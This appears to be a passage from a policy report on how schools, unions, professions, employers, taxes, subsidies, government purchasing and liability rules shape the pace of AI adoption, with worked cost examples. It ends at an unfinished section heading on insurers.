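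China restricts young children's use of AI while requiring schools to teach them about it. Under national guidelines from May 2025, primary pupils may not use open-ended generative tools on their own, although teachers can use them in class. Older pupils have more freedom but may not submit AI's answers as their own work. Since September 2025, Beijing has required every primary and secondary school to teach at least eight hours of AI lessons a year. China's rule for the youngest pupils resembles Norway's, but the lessons prepare children to use AI later, so China is a poor example of a country trying to slow AI in the long run.

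Estonia's AI Leap programme gives older pupils AI and trains their teachers to manage its use. It began in September 2025 with about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades and 3,000 teachers. The government works on it with private companies, including OpenAI. Estonian officials argued that pupils were already using chatbots, so schools could only choose between guided and unguided use. If they are right, the programme changes how pupils use AI more than whether they use it, and its largest effect on adoption may be among teachers. Counting the accounts it provides doesn't measure whether anyone learns more.

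### Universities

Universities leave much of the decision to lecturers, so a student may be allowed to use AI in one course but risk a misconduct charge for using it in another. According to Fournier and Łodzikowski, only 19% of higher-education institutions in a UNESCO survey had a formal AI policy by September 2025, and another 42% were developing one. By early 2025, 92% of undergraduates in Britain were already using AI in some form, the Higher Education Policy Institute found.

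Some universities are speeding up the spread of AI. In 2025 California State University paid about $17 million to provide ChatGPT to more than 460,000 students, and Ohio State University announced that every student would learn to use AI, starting with the class of 2029. A lecturer who wants to slow the spread can ban AI from graded work, but students can still ask a chatbot to explain a difficult reading before class.

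Some students are more likely than others to obey a ban on AI. When researchers at the Norwegian School of Economics asked students how they would respond to different rules, a ban on ChatGPT substantially widened the gap between men's and women's intended use, because women were more likely to say they would comply. Real behaviour may differ from these answers, but a ban that a university can't enforce may mostly slow adoption among conscientious students.

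### Whether AI lessons increase use

Governments that fund AI training usually assume that people who understand AI will use it more. Most young people have had too little training to test this assumption. In a survey from the first half of 2025, cited by Fournier and Łodzikowski, more than 80% of American pupils said their teachers had not explicitly taught them to use AI. One of the two works for Imagine Learning, which sells educational software, but the figure comes from other researchers.

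In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), the marketing scholars Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel used data from many countries and six further studies to show that people who knew less about AI were typically more willing to use it. These people tended to rate AI as less capable and less ethical than knowledgeable people did, so a higher opinion of it didn't explain their willingness. But AI seemed more magical to them, and they felt more awe when it did something that seems to require human qualities, such as writing a poem. For tasks that don't seem distinctively human, the pattern weakened or disappeared.

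These results compare people who already differed in knowledge, so they don't show the effect of taking a course. *Training for Technology* (2026) reports an experiment better suited to that question, in which 164 law students took a practice exam. One group had no AI, a second could choose to use a language model, and a third had the same choice after about ten minutes of training. Training raised the share who used the model from 26% to 41%, and trained students scored about a third of a letter grade higher than untrained ones with the same access. The groups were small, so the true effects could be considerably larger or smaller.

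Google reported a bigger rise from pilot schemes in Britain. Among women over 55 from poorer backgrounds, weekly use of AI rose from 17% to 56% within three months of a few hours' training. Training probably caused only part of the increase, because use was growing everywhere at the time. Google also sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

Information alone seems to have less effect on AI use. In a large Danish experiment, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard told some workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save in their jobs. The workers' beliefs and intentions changed, but their use of ChatGPT hardly did. Many said they needed training or that their employer restricted the tool.

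Training can make people less enthusiastic about AI and still increase its use, because using AI takes both willingness and ability. Suppose 60% of a group are willing to use AI and half of those know how, so 30% use it. After a course that makes AI seem less magical, only 50% are willing, but 90% of those know how, so use rises to 45%. A similar course could reduce use among teenagers, because nearly all of them can already work a chatbot. If 60% are willing at first and 95% of those know how, 57% use it. If 50% are willing after the course and all of those know how, use falls to 50%.

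A course's effect on AI use also depends on its content. Teaching students to write good instructions for a chatbot mostly makes them better at using one, while teaching them how language models produce false statements mostly makes them less in awe of the technology. Nobody has yet measured whether New York's compulsory lessons in bias and risk restrain use, but this difference makes them more likely to do so than the law students' ten minutes of practical training, especially among teenagers who taught themselves to use chatbots years ago.

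A course can also change which tasks people give to AI while leaving their total use about the same, and in schools the choice of tasks may matter more than the total. In an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave one group an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice and another a version designed to give hints instead of answers. The ordinary chatbot improved students' practice scores by 48%, but when they later took an exam without it, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. The version with hints improved practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam scores. Students with the ordinary chatbot didn't realise they had learned less, so they had no reason to use it more sparingly.

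## Unions, professions and employers

People who learned to use AI at school may get little chance to use it in their jobs. A hospital can spend an afternoon buying a tool that reads X-rays, but little changes until someone approves it for use on patients, works out what the radiologists will do instead, and agrees to take responsibility for its mistakes.

Managers make most decisions about using AI at work. Unions bargain over some of them, licensing boards decide which tasks only a qualified person may perform, and professional societies decide what work they will publish. Any of these groups can slow the use of AI, even where every employee has a capable chatbot on their phone.

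### The Hollywood writers' agreements

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The resulting agreement with the studios ran from 25 September 2023 to 1 May 2026. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists its main rules on the subject:

- A company can't require a writer to use AI software, but a writer may choose to use it if the company consents.
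- AI is not a writer, so nothing it writes counts as "literary material".
- If a company gives a writer an unpublished script that AI wrote, it must treat the writer as the script's first author.
- The company must tell writers if any material it gives them contains AI-generated text.

The agreement forbids studios from requiring writers to use AI, but it mostly works by reducing what studios can save by using it. Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for a new script and $40,000 for a rewrite. If an AI draft counted as the first version, the studio could generate one and hire a writer only to revise it, saving $60,000. Under the agreement an AI draft doesn't count, so the studio still owes the writer the full $100,000.

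Studios kept a lot of freedom to use AI. They can still give writers AI-written material to work from, according to the law firm Akin Gump's guide *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. They could also train AI on scripts they owned (Fortune, 2023). In September 2024 the studio Lionsgate agreed to let the AI company Runway train a custom model on its films and television shows.

The next agreement, which runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030, keeps the 2023 rules and adds one about training. A studio must notify the Guild when it licenses scripts to an AI developer, and must meet to discuss the deal if the Guild asks. The wording that WGA (2026) published covers only paid licences to unaffiliated companies that are training a commercial system for the public, so a custom model for one studio's own use, like Lionsgate's, would probably fall outside it. The Guild can bring up payment to writers at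 the meeting, but it can't veto the licence and has no guaranteed share of the money.

### The dockworkers' contract

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts of the United States. It went on strike for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation. In March 2025 it signed a contract lasting until 30 September 2030 with the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX). The *Master Contract* bans fully automated terminals, container-handling equipment that is "devoid of human interaction", and remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships.

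Most other new technology is allowed once the employer and the union agree on staffing. The employer has to notify the union before buying it, and they then have 120 days to negotiate locally. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute, and anything unresolved goes to arbitration within another 30 days. The arbitrator must give a binding decision within 30 days of the end of the arbitration. The union can therefore delay a machine by about seven months, plus the time the arbitration takes, but it can't veto one that the contract allows.

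The contract lets operators remotely control new cranes that stack containers in the yard, but each crane needs its own operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. If one person could otherwise supervise four cranes, this rule quadruples the number of operators needed at those times. Fortune (2025) described the bargain as giving employers more leeway to modernise in return for hiring new workers when they do.

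An employer that breaks these rules must pay $10,000 a day into a local fund for dockworkers, or $3.65 million a year. An experienced dockworker's basic pay is now $54 an hour, or about $108,000 for a year of 2,000 hours, so a year of penalties equals the basic pay of about 34 dockworkers. A large terminal might save more than that by automating. The union is also allowed to stop work if an employer refuses to acknowledge a violation, which is a stronger deterrent.

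Employers have tested these limits. Angell (2024) reported in *ILA targets rail-mounted gantry cranes amid impasse in port labor talks* that yard cranes of this kind entered two East Coast ports despite three earlier contracts. In a lawsuit described by WHRO (2025), the union said members found newly purchased ones going up in Norfolk, Virginia, in April 2025, a month after the new contract was signed. It accused the state's port authority and its chief executive of interfering with the contract. The authority replied that a separate company employed the dockworkers, so the contract didn't bind the authority. Chirls reported in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation* that a federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026 but left the union free to file it again. The dismissal did not settle whether the cranes broke the contract.

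West Coast dockworkers have a different union and a very different contract. It promises "no interference by the Union" when employers introduce labour-saving devices, according to the Pacific Maritime Association (2025), which represents the employers there. Fortune (2024) reported that driverless vehicles have eliminated hundreds of jobs at California's ports. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* credits the eastern contract with preventing terminals like one in Long Beach, where autonomous trucks and cranes replace human operators entirely. The contracts probably explain part of the difference in automation, but the ports also differ in size, land and traffic.

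The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) was charging for automation long before AI. When shipping containers began to replace loading cargo by hand, a 1960 arbitration award made employers pay up to $1 a ton on containers that other workers had packed or unpacked. Employers still pay the royalty at $1 a ton, but inflation has cut its value by about nine tenths. A union that charges for a technology instead of banning it has to keep renegotiating the fee to preserve its value.

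These contracts cover few people. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and most office workers, who can use AI for much of their work, have no contract that mentions AI.

### Laws that require a human driver

Unions that can't stop a technology through a contract can ask legislators to require a human operator. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to keep a trained person in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The state has since written rules for such trucks. In August 2026 the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, sued over the rules, claiming that they could eventually put about 400,000 people out of work, according to *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026).

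Minneapolis considered a similar requirement for driverless taxis in 2026, while Waymo was testing cars there. The proposal would have required a human monitor in each car, paid at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles that Minneapolis is considering requiring*). If a monitor earned $16 an hour and the car made two trips an hour, the rule would add $8 to the cost of each trip. Waymo could still have operated, but it would have lost the main saving that makes driverless taxis worth building.

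The Minneapolis City Council passed a driverless vehicle ordinance, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. On 15 October, an attempt to override the veto failed on a 7–5 vote, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. An override needed nine of the council's 13 votes. Supporters told MPR News that they would try again.

Drivers had more success in Massachusetts, where they only had to stop a new law. Governor Maura Healey's office had planned to legalise driverless taxi services as part of an economic development bill. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* that the office dropped the provision in spring 2026 after labour leaders objected, including leaders of a new union for more than 70,000 app-based drivers. Unions can slow a technology most easily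 where a new law is needed to permit it, because legislators can block it by doing nothing.

### Safety or incomes

Supporters of these rules usually say they protect both public safety and workers' jobs. In Minneapolis, they cited safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) reports that unions in Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the same two arguments to a city committee in October. Protecting incomes is a legitimate aim, but if it is the real reason for a restriction, evidence that the machine is safe won't end the restriction.

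The safety argument for putting human monitors in robotaxis is weak. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same 127 million miles, up to September 2025. But in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. A monitor might have prevented some of those errors, but people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver had been looking at her phone.

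Driverless trucks have a much shorter record than robotaxis. RAND, a research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that it had a lower death rate than human drivers. Aurora, a leading driverless truck company, had covered about 100,000 miles without a driver by October 2025. In May 2025 it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. A temporary requirement for a human operator is therefore easier to justify in trucks than in robotaxis, even though it would save drivers' jobs in both.

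Legislators can also address a danger from automation without reserving the job for humans. According to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), from 2028 California will allow fines of up to $10,000 when driverless cars block emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and will require companies to provide stronger operator support. Companies can comply by improving their software or employing people to move stuck cars, without putting a driver in each car.

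### Doctors, lawyers and licences

Licensing laws reserve certain acts, such as prescribing drugs or representing a client in court, for qualified people. Illinois's ban on AI therapy extends this approach to software. A licensed doctor or lawyer can usually let AI draft the work but must take responsibility for it.

Professional rules restrict those who offer a service much more than people who help themselves. In January 2023 DoNotPay abandoned a plan to have AI whisper arguments to a defendant in traffic court. Its chief executive said he dropped the plan after state bar officials warned him that he could go to jail. But a defendant can still prepare for the hearing at home by asking a chatbot what to say.

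Professional rules also affect whether AI is profitable. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised that lawyers who charge by the hour may bill only for the time they spend, even if AI makes them faster. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour and uses AI to cut a ten-hour task to two hours loses $2,400 unless she finds other work or switches to fixed fees. The rule protects clients, but it gives hourly lawyers a reason to adopt AI slowly.

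Research on licensing in general gives some support to the suspicion that it protects incomes. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing went with better quality in only two of 12 studies, and that licensing raised prices in nine of 11. But those studies compared stricter and looser rules for human workers, so they don't show how patients would fare if software with no medical licence treated them.

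In January 2026, Utah began to let an AI system made by Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the system can work without a doctor approving each one. The pilot excludes riskier drugs such as opioid painkillers. Ending the human check once the system has a good enough record suits a rule meant to protect safety. A licensing board that mainly wanted to protect incomes would have no reason to set such an end point.

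### A conference that makes authors explain their work

A profession can also limit the effects of AI while letting its members use it. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* expresses concern that reviewers would have too many papers to discuss properly, and that speakers would not be able to answer basic questions about their own results.

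Each person may now author at most five submissions. Every paper is public and carries its authors' names from the start, so weak work can damage their reputations. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but authors must disclose any substantial use. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires all listed authors to be human.

The most unusual rule comes from STOC. Its *Author Video Instructions* require a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the problem, the result and the ideas behind the proof. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but an author must appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. An author could still read out a script written by AI, and live questions would expose this better than a video can.

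The limit did not keep the numbers down. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. The list it posted in November shows 1,665, or about 17 for each of the 99 programme committee members. A cap of five restrains only the most prolific authors, so it does not affect somebody who submits a single AI-written paper. The video is better aimed at that person. Its effect will be clearer once the committee announces its decisions in February and authors have to answer questions in June.

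STOC could act quickly because its committee only had to vote, and it has influence because researchers want a place at a prestigious conference. But they can publish rejected papers elsewhere, so the rules protect the conference's standards more than they slow the use of AI in research.

### Employers' bans and what staff do anyway

Most workers' access to AI depends on their employer, and early bans rarely lasted. The bank JPMorgan restricted ChatGPT in February 2023, and Samsung banned chatbots from company devices that May after engineers pasted confidential code into one. By 2025 JPMorgan had given about 200,000 employees its own AI tool, built on models from outside developers. The bank's restriction only delayed official use and changed which product staff used.

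Many employees use AI at work without permission. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries in the winter of 2024–25. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted breaking their employer's AI policies, and 57% said they had hidden their use. In a 2025 survey by another consultancy, BCG, 54% of employees said they would use AI tools without authorisation. These figures could be too high, because both consultancies sell advice on managing AI and people who say they would break a rule may not do it. They could also be too low, because people who hide their AI use from their boss may also hide it from a survey.

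Employers still have considerable influence. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, whose experiment on Danish workers appears in the previous section, also surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations in 2024. Where employers encouraged the use of chatbots, 83% of workers had used them for work, compared with 47% where employers didn't. Encouragement may not have caused the whole difference, since firms that promote AI may attract staff who already like it. Almost half of workers used chatbots without encouragement, although many of their employers had not banned them.

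An employer's ban on AI works best against uses that need the employer's systems. An employee can ask a chatbot on her phone to improve an email, but she can't connect an AI agent to the company's payroll without help from its technical staff. Hidden use also spreads more slowly, because colleagues don't see it and can't copy it. And an employee who secretly finishes a report in half the time has reason to keep the saved hours for herself, so her manager never learns that the job could change. A ban may therefore do a lot to stop the firm from reorganising around AI, even if it does little to stop people from trying it.

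Employees' private accounts can weaken a union's or works council's control over AI at work. German law gives works councils, which represent a firm's employees, a say over technology that can monitor staff. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg ruled that a company didn't need its council's consent to let employees use ChatGPT through their own accounts in a web browser. The company hadn't installed the software and couldn't see what employees typed, so it wasn't using ChatGPT to monitor them. The council would have had a much stronger claim if the company had bought accounts that recorded employees' use.

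## Prices, taxes, subsidies, purchasing and liability

Even when staff accept AI, their employer has to decide whether it is worth the money. The benefit is usually saved staff time, and the costs include the product, reorganising work and mistakes. Governments, developers and insurers can change these costs and benefits without banning anything.

### How a firm decides

A hypothetical accounting firm is considering an AI tool that would save $60,000 of staff time a year and cost $20,000 a year. Retraining staff and rewriting procedures would cost a one-time $75,000, or $25,000 a year spread over three years. The tool's mistakes would do $20,000 of harm in an average year, but the firm expects to pay for only half of that because some clients would never notice a mistake and others wouldn't sue. The firm would end up $5,000 a year better off, so it buys the tool.

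| Thousands of dollars a year | Saving | Price | Reorganising | Firm's bill for mistakes | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60 | 20 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| 30% tax on the price | 60 | 26 | 25 | 10 | −1 |
| Subsidy of half the price | 60 | 10 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Firm must pay for all harm | 60 | 20 | 25 | 20 | −5 |
| Seller must pay for all harm and raises its price to match | 60 | 40 | 25 | 0 | −5 |

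The tax stops the purchase only because the firm had little to gain. A firm that expected to gain $50,000 would still buy the tool.

The two liability rules have the same result here because the seller passes its whole bill on to customers. But a seller can often prevent mistakes more cheaply than its customers can, since it can fix a fault once for all of them. Suppose it improves the tool until mistakes cost $5,000 a year per customer, and raises its price by the same amount. The firm buying the tool then gains $10,000 a year, twice as much as with no intervention. Making sellers liable can therefore speed adoption.

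Once the firm has reorganised to use the AI tool, it can't recover what it spent on reorganising by giving the tool up. Giving it up would lose the firm $30,000 a year without the tax, or $24,000 with it. A tax on AI is therefore much better at delaying new users than at making existing ones quit.

Firms rarely know how much they would save by using AI. A briefing by Brookings (2026), an American think tank, cites a study in which generative AI raised customer-support workers' output by 15% on average, and a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools from early 2025. It also notes that firms hesitate to expand their use of AI where mistakes carry legal, safety or reputational risks.

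### Tax breaks for firms that adopt AI

Singapore offers one of the most generous subsidies. A business can deduct from its taxable income four times the first S$50,000 it spends on AI each year, according to *Enterprise Innovation Scheme (EIS)*, a guide from the country's tax authority, IRAS. The deduction is available for the tax years 2027 and 2028, which are mostly based on the previous year's profits. Subscriptions, licences and services such as consultancy and training qualify, but servers and other hardware do not. The deduction therefore favours firms that rent AI over those that buy machines to run an open-weight model.

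Singapore taxes company profits at 17%, so a company that spends S$50,000 on AI would normally save S$8,500 in tax. Under the scheme it saves S$34,000, which reduces its cost after tax from S$41,500 to S$16,000.

Many small firms will gain less. Singapore exempts about half of a company's first S$200,000 of profit from tax, so a deduction from that income is worth about half as much. A firm that makes a loss gets no immediate benefit. Firms can't exchange the AI deduction for cash, as they can the scheme's other deductions, such as those for research and training.

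Singapore has other programmes for firms that need more help. It has set aside more than S$45 million to help manufacturers adopt AI, with ready-made tools for tasks such as scheduling production and predicting when machines will fail, according to CNA's *More than S$45 million set aside to help Singapore manufacturers adopt AI* (2026). Three further programmes offer smaller businesses up to 12,000 places, according to CNA's *Johnson Poh on AI adoption among SMEs* (2026). People who take certain AI courses will also get premium AI tools free for six months, under a plan in the Ministry of Finance's *Harness AI as a Strategic Advantage* (2026).

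The deduction's effect can't be measured yet because companies will first claim it in 2027. Brookings cites an official report that AI adoption among small firms in Singapore had already risen from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024, largely because generative tools had become easy to get. Much of the subsidy may therefore go to firms that would have bought AI anyway. If 100 firms would each have spent S$50,000 on AI without the deduction and 20 more do so because of it, the government gives each of the 120 firms S$25,500 in extra tax relief, or S$153,000 for each additional adopter.

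### What has worked for small firms

Discounts have a poor record when firms don't know what they need. In January 2022 the British government began offering small firms up to £5,000 off approved business software, hoping to reach as many as 100,000. It closed the scheme about a year later because so few firms had used it.

Advice addresses this problem more directly. OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence* describes 19 institutions in the G7 countries and Singapore that help firms adopt AI. In the American Manufacturing Extension Partnership, for example, a small manufacturer describes a problem to its local centre, whose staff visit the factory, look for places where AI might help and work with the firm to build a solution. The partnership has more than 1,450 advisers and experts at about 430 locations. Institutions told the OECD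 that firms' uncertainty about the return on investment was a significant barrier, and that managers often underestimated how much they would have to change.

The OECD held most of its interviews between April and August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and did not measure whether the services raised adoption. The economist Ron Jarmin evaluated older American advisory services for manufacturers and found that labour productivity grew 3.4% to 16% more at client factories than at comparable ones between 1987 and 1992. The result is encouraging, but it concerns productivity rather than adoption, and firms that ask for help may be better managed than firms that don't.

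In an experiment with 515 start-ups, Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning showed a randomly chosen group how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. The start-ups in that group found about 44% more uses for AI than the rest. This suggests that examples can persuade firms that already have access to AI to use more of it, though established firms might respond less because start-ups are unusually free to reorganise.

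Cheap AI advice can also do harm. In an experiment in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners an AI mentor. Owners who had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, but those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, partly because they asked for help with harder problems. The average effect was close to zero.

CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious* proposes that American colleges train young people to install AI at local firms through course projects, internships and jobs. In return, the government would pay more of the overhead costs of participating colleges' research. The students would give firms time and some skill, which a tax deduction doesn't provide. A government that wanted slower adoption could leave such services unfunded. This would slow small firms most, because large ones can hire their own experts.

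### Proposals to tax automation

No major economy has yet enacted a broad tax on AI use. Bill Gates suggested in 2017 that governments tax robots that replace workers. In May 2025 Amodei suggested that AI companies might pay the government about 3% of the revenue from each use of their models. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a "robot tax" on large companies that October. South Korea came closest to taxing automation in 2017, when it reduced a tax break for firms that invested in automated equipment.

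Whether a tax slows the spread of AI depends on its size. If a developer passed a 3% charge on to customers in full, the hypothetical accounting firm would pay another $600 a year and still buy the tool. Amodei's suggested tax would raise money to help displaced workers, but it would hardly slow adoption.

Existing taxes favour machines over people. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the effective American tax rate was more than 25% on labour but only about 5% on equipment and software. A legislature could therefore slow automation without a new tax, by cutting payroll taxes or ending tax breaks for equipment. Congress did the opposite in July 2025, when it again let firms deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately.

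Economists who support a robot tax often want it to be temporary. In a model by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, the government should tax robots only until today's routine workers, who can no longer easily change occupation, have retired. This resembles the argument that slower diffusion gives people time to adjust, but here the need for extra time ends when those workers retire.

Any such tax would need a definition of AI. Singapore's definition is broad enough to cover most software that makes predictions or recommendations, and its tax authority, IRAS, tells firms to divide spending that is only partly on AI "on a reasonable basis". A firm that has reason to call its software AI to get a deduction would call it ordinary software to avoid a tax.

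A tax on AI purchases would miss free models. Airbnb and DoorDash both use Chinese open-weight models and told congressional investigators that they had paid the developers nothing, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The tax would give other firms a reason to switch to free models. A tax on computing power would cover more of this use, but firms could avoid it by renting servers abroad.

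### Free and nearly free AI

Developers have subsidised the spread of AI more widely than governments have. Most chatbots have a free version, and in 2025 several companies also gave away paid versions. OpenAI offered people in India a year of ChatGPT Go, a cheap subscription plan. Google offered 18 months of its paid plan to customers of the Indian telephone company Jio, and the search company Perplexity made a similar offer to the 360 million customers of Jio's rival Airtel. Google also gave university students in several countries a free year.

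These offers bring in users before competitors can and build habits that people may later pay to keep. In the Bass model, they raise p. In countries where few people could afford an American subscription, they also raise M, the eventual number of users. The increase in M lasts only if people pay when the offer ends or find the free version good enough.

Making an AI product free does little to encourage adoption by a firm whose main cost is reorganising. Ball (2024) notes in *Building America's Applied AI Workforce* that AI models that could spot faulty products on an assembly line had been available for more than five years, some of them free, but that factories without the right skills might not see how to use them. By the same reasoning, a higher price would discourage casual users more than a factory that had rebuilt its inspection line around AI.

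Developers control the free versions of their AI products and can withdraw them quickly. They have good reasons to do so, since serving free users takes chips and a company with public shareholders has to make a profit eventually. But if one developer does this alone, the main effect is to send users to a rival.

### Government as a customer

A government can speed adoption by buying AI for its own staff. The US General Services Administration negotiates purchases for other agencies. In August 2025, under its OneGov programme, it agreed deals with OpenAI and Anthropic to provide their chatbots for $1 a year. Google charged 47 cents per agency. The bulk deals also saved agencies from negotiating their own contracts, which can take months.

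The nominal prices probably sped up agencies' adoption of generative AI, which was already growing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the uses of generative AI reported by 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Nominal prices also make it easy for agencies to become dependent on a supplier that can charge far more once the deal expires.

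Governments can also use purchasing to keep a product out of their own agencies. The Pentagon did this in 2026 with Anthropic's products, after signing a $200 million contract with the company in July 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion, describes how the dispute developed. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

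Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal designations, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. The courts reached different results:

- **San Francisco, 27 August.** Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", a ruling covered by Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. According to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, the department may still choose another supplier. It may not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with the company.
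- **Washington, 25 September.** An appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It restricts the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

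The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic has probably done little to slow military use of AI. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use the technology, and OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks within days of Anthropic's refusal. Anthropic lost a customer, and contractors had to keep Claude out of their military work. The larger effect may be on other developers, who have seen that they can lose government business by restricting how their models are used. Government purchasing can therefore weaken the limits developers set for themselves.

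### Keeping Chinese models out of government work

The federal government has also begun to exclude some Chinese AI. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove and stop buying DeepSeek's products and other companies' products developed with them. The order became public on 19 October, according to the Associated Press story *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). The department's concerns included the location of DeepSeek's servers in China and the possibility that Chinese authorities could get sensitive American data. A broader bipartisan bill, reported by MeriTalk, would bar agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party or other foreign adversaries, unless the agencies got special approval.

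In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen compare these models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. Congress's intelligence committee warned against that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The report's 12 non-binding recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

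A ban on using Chinese models in federal contract work could affect many firms that never sell AI to the government. Companies with federal contracts employ about a fifth of American workers, and some would find it easier to drop a Chinese model everywhere than to prove that no federal project used it. That is hard to prove because anyone can download a model, adapt it and rename it. The committees therefore also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

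Replacing a model can be slow. Prokerala reports that DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It also says DoorDash estimates that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.

Airbnb runs its versions of the Chinese models on American servers. The committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, but they still worry about hidden flaws in the models' behaviour and about depending on Chinese developers, who could change their terms. They also warn that Chinese models are increasingly good at hacking, but criminals could still download these models even if DoorDash were stopped from using them.

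The committees found that no American open-weight model matched the Chinese ones on both price and performance. A ban on the Chinese models would therefore raise costs for the firms it covers and slow their use of AI somewhat, unless the government also followed the recommendation to develop American alternatives.

### Who pays when AI causes harm

At present, an organisation that uses AI often has to pay for the AI's mistakes. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The sum was trivial, but a bank or hospital held liable in the same way for an AI's advice or diagnosis could owe millions.

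Sellers can voluntarily take on some of their customers' legal risk. Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend business customers who are sued for copyright infringement over what its Copilot assistant produces, and to pay any damages. This removes a cost that a small customer could not estimate or afford.

Legislatures can also shift the cost of harm onto makers. By 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology is too complex for the person to prove a defect, a court can presume one. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses, so it matters more to makers of medical software than to a bank whose AI unfairly refuses loans. Companies can't claim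 under it for their own losses.

In the United States, the proposed RISE Act of 2025 would have protected developers from many lawsuits over AI that professionals such as doctors use, provided the developers published enough information about their models. This might have encouraged developers to sell medical tools, but doctors, who would have remained liable, might have been slower to use them.

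### Why insurers are excluding AI

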